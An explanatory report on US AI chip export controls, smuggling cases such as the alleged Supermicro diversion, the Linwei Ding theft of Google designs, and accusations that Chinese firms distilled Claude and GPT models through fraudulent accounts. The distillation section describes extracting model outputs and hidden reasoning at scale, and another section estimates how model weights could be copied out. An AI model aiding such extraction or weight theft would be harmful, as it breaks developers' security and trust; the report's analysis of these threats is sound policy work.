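# AI espionage, chip smuggling and military AI as grounds for verification and export controls

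## What is controlled, and what the evidence is meant to prove

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, over weeks or months of training, until the model can do useful things with text, images or code. The computers use AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most powerful ones to China, mainly, by its own account, because of what the Chinese military could do with them. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers to China anyway, and prosecutors and companies have accused engineers and rival firms of taking designs and copying models. Some people cite this record to argue for tighter export controls, and others to argue for an international agreement,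 with inspections, that would limit AI development everywhere. Because these proposals have different aims, the record has to prove different things to support each one.

### Chips, weights and know-how

AI developers need chips, trained models and the knowledge of how to build both, and a government can try to withhold any of them from a rival.

Chips are physical goods. Analysts usually measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022, that would supply the same capacity. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training, and a thief can copy the file while the owner still has the original. Know-how covers chip designs, software and training methods, and much of it is in engineers' heads. A developer can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without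 stealing a file, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

US rules have tried to control all of these, but unevenly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted chips and related software and technology in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It also told Americans that they needed a license to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS added controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished American models in January 2025 under the broad AI Diffusion Rule, which the second Trump administration rescinded within months.

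Chips are by far the easiest of these to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its inspection scheme on this, because AI chips are expensive and specialized, a leading developer needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. The same researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

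The number of chips needed depends on the size of the training run, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If it sustains 40% of that rate, the run takes 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 2,000 chips working for two months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need nearly 50,000 chips for the same time. Buying and running chips on that scale leaves invoices, freight records and electricity bills.

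Counting chips measures computing capacity, but an inspector would still have to find out what the chips were doing. A fixed ceiling on computation also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same amount of computation. To find chips sold before counting began, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and mandatory reporting with intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption and short-notice inspections. They have no comparable quantity to measure for research, so they rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers.

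### US chip controls to 2025

The first Trump administration relied mostly on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive controlled items only under license. The administration added the telecommunications company Huawei to the list, among others. A listed company's business can escape these restrictions if it is sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS never listed Honor, and Honor resumed licensing foreign technology.

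In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling the chips themselves, whoever in China was buying them. It created one new category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them, and said it would presume against granting most licenses. BIS justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance that already existed or were under development. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve electronic warfare and signals intelligence, to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens.

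The new rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company made versions for China that fell outside it. These versions, the A800 and H800, had a slower link between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The link matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results. But the chips were still quite useful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

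In October 2023 BIS closed this gap, in part by looking at a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Slowing the link doesn't change a chip's TPP. BIS also began to consider performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer working cores than the H100 but fast memory, which suits it better to running models than to training them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to around 220,000 H100s, before the US government intervened again.

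That intervention came in April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a license for the H20. The government lifted the restriction in July, and in August BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. China then restricted H20 imports, after its officials had raised security concerns about the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, again for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

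The reversals in export policy complicate any argument based on smuggling. An H20 that reached China without a license in June 2025 was contraband, but by the end of August Nvidia had approval to sell the same model there. The number of chips counted as smuggled therefore depends on the date as well as the hardware.

### Controls that one state imposes, limits that several accept

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places, users or uses without a license. A state can impose one without the consent of the countries it affects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its chip control "unilateral" and said it would replace it if a group of supplier countries adopted a common one, but the buyers would not have agreed to that control either. China has not promised to help the United States enforce these rules. Epoch AI notes that selling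 export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users there, and that Chinese regulators set terms in 2020 requiring Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

Parties to an arms control agreement accept limits on themselves and arrange to verify one another's compliance. Verification may include inspections, to which the inspected state consents, and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other ways of watching that need no one's permission. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, including their own. Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up the American lead in AI, which US export controls exist to protect.

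The two instruments can overlap. The same draft contains export controls aimed at countries that stay outside the coalition, and a supplier that already tracks where its chips go would have a head start on the inventory that an agreement needs. But evidence that export controls need better enforcement is not evidence that a treaty could work, because a treaty depends on the other state's consent.

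### Military AI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Military AI and superintelligence also pose different dangers. Military AI is AI used for war or intelligence at today's levels of capability, such as target recognition, planning, drones and cyber operations. Governments already have it and are buying more. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum describes an order to the Secretary of War to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and no such system is known to exist. A model that picks out tanks in drone footage can help one army beat another without coming near that threshold. People who fear superintelligence worry chiefly that nobody could control it, whichever country built it, so it would endanger its owner even if no soldier ever used it. The same chips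 can be used for both, so the two subjects get mixed together in policy debates.

A change in official American terminology has now made the confusion worse. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. According to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term means whatever "artificial intelligence" already means in federal statute. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* are broad, covering any machine-based system, which would include a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans.

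*What’s In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that the order changes no statute and leaves earlier regulations as they were. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 therefore still use the term "AI". Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact.

Prosecutors adopted the term immediately. In early October, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, a California businessman whom they have charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, a federal prosecutor speaks of protecting "our advanced Super Intelligence technology". The servers held Nvidia chips, including the A100 and the four-year-old H100. The term also appears in the name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on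 controls and audits for advanced models that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on the day of the renaming. The accord is not a treaty and does not prohibit superintelligence.

### What people infer from theft and smuggling

The Lui case is so far only a charge, and much of the evidence in this field is no stronger. A guilty plea or conviction establishes what a defendant did, while an indictment states what prosecutors believe they can prove. A newspaper investigation may rest on sources nobody else can question, and any estimate of total smuggling requires assumptions about undetected shipments. Epoch AI warns that the allegations behind its own figures are largely unproven in court.

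Evidence that chips crossed a border shows demand for them, but only evidence about the eventual user can show what they were wanted for. People commonly infer from cases like this one that rivals want the technology enough to break the law for it, and prosecutors do allege that Lui sold servers to the Chinese government. But a smuggler mainly wants money. According to Epoch AI, resale prices may be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, which is enough to motivate a middleman with no interest in strategy. His customers may want the chips for an online shop or for a missile program.

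The case also suggests that buyers' written declarations are not enough. The indictment describes false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, countries where this hardware could be sent without a license. One purchase order covered 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. This would be diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a destination or user other than the declared one. If the account is true, it is a good argument for end-use checks, in which officials visit to see whether a product is in the declared place and put to the declared use.

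Smuggling cases are a weaker argument about treaties, because they bear only indirectly on whether Beijing would keep a promise it had made. In this case, the person accused of lying is a trader in California, and the Chinese government had promised nothing about the servers. American sellers also break the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that the software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 in a case about sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

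The inference that controls leak and need enforcement is better supported. Epoch AI's median estimate, with a wide margin of error, is that 660,000 H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, drew the usual conclusion before a House panel in April 2026, asking Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). But some of what people call leakage is legal, and enforcement against smugglers does not stop it. Companies can design chips to fall just under a threshold, and Chinese customers can rent computing capacity abroad, which US rules generally allow.

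People who want an agreement add that uncounted chips could defeat it. A country with a large unrecorded stock of chips when inspections began could secretly train a forbidden model, which is why Scher and colleagues want to track new chips from the factory onward. The seriousness of the danger depends on how many missing chips one party could gather in one place without anyone noticing their power use. Stopping smugglers would not remove the danger, since the chips that China buys lawfully or makes itself would also need counting.

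The same facts also support a gloomier reading, in which controls and verification both fail. If the United States cannot keep track of goods its own companies sell, even with licensing law, customs officers and criminal penalties, an international inspectorate with fewer powers might do worse. Controls may also backfire. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they have made limited progress toward their goals and have clearly accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. American export records will not show chips made in Chinese factories.

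China adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before the export controls, so the controls can at most have sped up that effort. Under an agreement, unlike under the controls, China would have committed to declare its chips, admit inspectors and prosecute its own smugglers. Its record from a time when it had no such duties cannot settle whether it would fulfill them, though a skeptic may doubt that it would. A list of known smuggling cases also cannot show how often controls fail, because it includes only the shipments that investigators managed to trace. It omits the shipments they missed and the buyers who never tried because the chips were too hard to get.

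## Theft of AI designs and models: the Google case and the distillation accusations

The best-documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of doing it to benefit China. The judge has since thrown out the part of the verdict about China, and both sides are appealing. American developers and officials have also accused several Chinese companies of copying finished models by asking them millions of questions. Those accusations rest mostly on the accusers' own records, which outsiders have not been able to check.

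### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the data centers where it trains and runs its models. According to the trial evidence summarized in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

The pages described Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and its systems of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single machine. Chips in a large cluster lose time whenever they wait for one another's results, so someone who knew how Google limits that waiting could get more training out of the same hardware. The Justice Department's list of secrets does not include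 the weights of any model.

Accounts of the case give different totals because some count everything Ding uploaded and others count only the alleged trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The government claimed that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, and The Wire China's account of the trial puts the pages with alleged secrets at 2,425.

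He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. According to The Wire China, a member of Google's security team testified that the pasting stripped out author names and folder labels, which the company's software used to flag suspicious activity. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day.

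In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 of the files, and an investigator phoned Ding, who was in China looking for investors. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Nobody at Google noticed that his laptop was in China while his badge was registering at the office, where an intern was swiping it for him.

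Later that month someone outside the company told Google about a talk Ding had given in Beijing. Google went back through its logs, found the rest of the uploads and called in the FBI, whose agents searched his house on January 6, 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) credits Google's logging with giving investigators enough evidence to bring charges. That seems right, but the logs only became useful after the tip, and a thief who hadn't promoted himself in public might not have been caught.

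### Ding's startup and the Chinese state

The talk in Beijing was a sales pitch. In mid-2022, a few weeks after his first uploads, Ding had accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing startup. He left in 2023 and founded Zhisuan to build clusters of AI chips for training large models. In November he circulated a document about Google's platform with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That month MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that invests in startups, signed an agreement for 7% of Zhisuan.

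Ding also sought support from the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, one of many that pay skilled people to come to work in China. In his application he said he would help the country reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. The Wire China reports that he met that autumn with Lingang Group, a state-owned company that he said would invest 10 million yuan, and with officials of a government industrial zone in Chongqing. His slides listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputing company, as a prospective customer.

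It is unclear how much the files would have helped Ding. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. Their closest evidence of sharing was a video he made for his MiraclePlus application, which an executive there watched. Prosecutors say it showed him explaining Google's technology as if it were his own product. A defense expert found it "very implausible" that someone could rebuild any part of Google's system from the 105 documents. The expert was testifying for Ding, but an earlier version of the pitch had failed with the investment firm Sinovation Ventures partly because it had too little implementation detail.

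The business also depended on hardware. In February 2023, Ding and Rongshu's chairman discussed a plan to acquire a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia A100s or H100s. The United States had restricted sales of both to China four months earlier.

### The verdict and what is left of it

The jury took less than three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for trade-secret theft. To convict him of it, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls, but not that Beijing had arranged the theft. Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on this last point before the trial, when he refused to dismiss the case.

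On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He objected largely because the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended in the spring of 2023, while their evidence about state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing before the ruling, prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the state in mind from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft. Ding's own lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences", so the acquittal was partly due to how the government argued its case.

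Even the autumn evidence did not persuade the judge, Chhabria, that Ding was working for Beijing. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and nothing indicated that he meant to hand secrets to an official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that the evidence suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". One objection is that a state agency that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it whatever the seller's motive, and an appeals court may have to decide how much weight that carries. The judge had no doubts about the theft itself. When he refused a new trial in June, he cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

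On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range is zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the offense. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

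The courts have established that an insider stole Google's designs to help start a company in China, but not that the Chinese government asked for, received or used them. The acquittal does not prove that the government had no interest in the designs, since the judge found only that the evidence fell short of the criminal standard. Many statements about the case, including an FBI official's statement that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government", date from January and no longer describe the legal position.

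On October 19, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a January 2023 law requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The provision the article cites covers theft for private gain, so the department did not need to rely on the espionage counts.

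The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds. Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, so the sanctions presumably affect MiraclePlus most. Yet at trial prosecutors argued that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus, among others. They said he had set up an email account in a Google vice president's name to give himself a reference. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said China's AI achievements had "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets.

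### How many chips a stolen model needs

Ding's files would have helped someone build a machine for training models, while a thief who took a finished model's weights could skip the training.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in total, have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes together. That holds the weights and leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The weights alone would fill 25 chips at two bytes per parameter and would fit on seven at half a byte.

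A thief who has a model's weights does not have to train it. At the working rate assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 and almost 500 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

He would still have only one copy running. It could serve a number of people at once, but not a whole country, and a thousand copies would take 16,000 chips. A few copies might be enough for a small team of hackers. A state that wanted to use the model across its industry or research institutes would need a large data center, so chip controls would still limit how much it could use the stolen model.

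Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outbound traffic from the servers holding the weights to one megabyte a second, the same copy would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff some time to notice. Ding's PDF files were far smaller, and he took them gradually over a year, so his success does not show that he could have stolen a model.

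Few losses of model weights are publicly known, and the best known was a leak rather than espionage. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The same year a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he had not reached the systems where the company keeps its models. The short record is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

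The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers taking an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
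| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems, reducing the number of people who can access them and running a program against insider threats. They thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. Ding would count as a level 3 attacker, and he got past Google's defenses for documents with a notes app. Companies usually guard weights more closely than documents, but a state that recruited an engineer in his position would start with an advantage. An export license requirement like the one Washington briefly imposed on weights would not have stopped Ding or such an engineer.

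### The accusations of distillation

A company can distill a rival's model without a break-in by querying it as an ordinary customer and training its own model on the answers. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Some of this copying is done openly. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

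In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a much larger scale and under false names. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of under 700 per account.

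AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, citing Anthropic's report, attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, therefore accounted for about 1% of the traffic. Its exchanges still outnumbered the Shanghai researchers' training examples by about fourteen to one, so even a small share could matter if the questions were well chosen.

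Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. Such attribution is difficult because customers in China often connect through middlemen. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a gray market of "transfer stations" that forward requests and get around regional blocks. It recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. These patterns can show that someone is harvesting answers, but identifying who is responsible requires more evidence.

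In this advisory, published in September, the US government made the accusation itself. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies in Anthropic's report, and said that they had extracted billions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one) since at least late 2024. It also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the practice, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered it.

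At least one detail in the advisory is hard to reconcile with the dates it gives. The advisory lists about a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the stated period. The discrepancy doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it suggests that the details need checking. Anyone who tried to check them would have less access to the evidence than the agencies do.

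OpenAI followed on September 30. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company said it had disrupted a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

The news site The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to back this up, and that similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other.

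Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, at a July meeting in Chengdu, called distillation standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September Beijing was warning of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

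### Whether distillation is theft

Ding copied documents from an internal Google site without the right to take them, whereas a company that distills Claude or GPT keeps answers that the developer sold to it. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic says that the February campaigns also broke its regional restrictions. Much of the accusation therefore amounts to breach of contract by customers who lied about who they were.

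The word "theft" best fits the extraction of hidden reasoning. Developers keep this reasoning from customers, so extracting it by trickery looks more like taking a secret than saving ordinary answers does. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft". His wording implies that some distillation does not cross that line, but he didn't say where the line was.

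People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what its data would have cost without distillation, so the figure is a poor guide to what an independent developer would have to spend.

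Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but Reuters found no instructions in them for companies to distill American models.

### Where chip controls help

The kind of know-how Ding stole is of little use without chips, which strengthens the case for chip controls. His own plans began with a large purchase of Nvidia hardware. But know-how can also make up for some missing chips, and FDD argues that Ding's expertise was in the kind of system Chinese firms could use to do this. For example, if better software raised the share of a cluster's chip capacity spent on useful work from 30% to 40%, the owner would gain as much as if he had bought a third more chips. That would make the software worth stealing, though a small cluster would still be much less powerful than a large one.

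For stolen weights the priorities are reversed, and protection has to come mainly from the developer's own security. Sixteen chips are few enough to buy from a reseller or to have already, and no export control could keep so few out of a country the size of China.

Distillation falls somewhere between the two, and chip controls may even make the problem worse. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use one expensive answer from an American model many times. Tighter controls strengthen that incentive, but they still have some effect, since distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does and developers still have to train the new model. Under an international agreement that capped the size of training runs, distillation would weaken the cap, as better algorithms do.

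Developers' defenses seem to help, though perhaps not for long. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's sources, the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defenses were looser. The three agencies therefore want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts. That would still miss anyone who buys ordinary users' conversations from third parties, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop than direct querying.

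Anything more would need Beijing's help, and one small sign suggests that Chinese developers might follow its guidance. Reuters reports, citing a single source, that developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of their answers. The ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

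## The Supermicro case: how AI servers were allegedly diverted

A company that copies a rival's model still needs chips to train its own version and serve it to customers. The largest case US prosecutors have brought over smuggling such chips to China involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of its founders and two other men with selling servers to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing it would pass them on to China. One of the three has since pleaded guilty. The founder denies the charges and will go on trial in March 2027.

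Supermicro builds data center servers with chips it buys from Nvidia. It accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg figures in Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who was a senior vice president and board member. His co-defendants are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors have not charged the company. According to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the alleged conduct broke company policies.

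### From the order to China

No jury has heard the prosecutors' account of the route, and Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt. The main official summary is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

By that account, Liaw and Chang directed executives of the Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, while working closely with brokers who had customers in China. The charging papers identify the buyer only as Company-1 and do not name the Chinese customers. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the hardware included Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips.

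The license requirement covered China and Hong Kong, but Business Standard reports that as late as March 2026 the United States required no license for Nvidia chips going to countries like Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the paperwork listed such a country as the destination, the seller could rely on its own judgment of the customer. A license application would have given a US official a reason to ask who Company-1 was.

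The AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived global framework from January 2025, would have extended licensing to Southeast Asia from mid-May that year. When Washington announced the rule, Liaw allegedly messaged a Company-1 executive, urging him to hurry the orders through before May 13, according to Business Standard. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, a fifth of Company-1's total purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May.

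The H100 servers in the Lui case cost roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with eight chips each, or around 14,500 chips. That is seven times as many as a two-month training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would need. Servers with newer chips cost more, so there may have been fewer of them, but each would have been more powerful.

If the message is genuine, Liaw expected the license requirement to get in the way. That is some evidence in favor of requiring licenses for sales to countries that smugglers use as a stopover, although people willing to forge documents for a company's compliance staff might also have forged them for a licensing officer.

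According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly managed the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

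The leases must have shown space for about 9,000 servers, the number that $2.5 billion would buy at $280,000 each. An H100 server with eight chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, so Company-1 would have needed about 90 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 75,000 American homes use on average. A lease is easy to forge, but a power supply that large needs its own grid connection, and the local power company would know whether it existed.

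A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) called the scheme "pretty sophisticated" and said the compliance function had apparently not detected it. The indictment, however, suggests that compliance staff had suspicions and that a board member helped override them. An export control that relies on sellers to police their customers is weak when one of the seller's own directors vouches for the customer.

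Supermicro had also looked for diversion earlier. In 2024 its auditor, EY, resigned while the board was investigating concerns that EY had raised. The director who led the investigation reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around export controls. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that by the prosecutors' dates the smuggling was going on at the time. The 11 transactions may not have included any with Company-1, or Company-1's paperwork may have looked fine.

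US customs officers had less chance of catching anything, because many of the servers went first from the United States to Supermicro's own facilities in Taiwan, and these shipments held real Supermicro products. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Customs officers in the transit country could have opened the boxes, but the Justice Department mentions no inspection there. Nobody in China had a duty to stop the shipments, since selling these chips is legal there.

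### What the inspectors saw

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, about three months after the rush. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. The department has published photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse.

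In December the Commerce Department carried out its own end-use check. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for it by unpacking some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and then packing the dummies in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work, which makes this one of the better-supported allegations in the case. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

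It is unclear whether the dummies fooled the officer, because the Justice Department describes the attempt to pass the inspection but not the result. Charges followed three months later. Even if the dummies looked real, a warehouse of idle servers might have aroused suspicion, since AI servers lose value quickly and a company that had really spent $2.5 billion on them would want most of them running.

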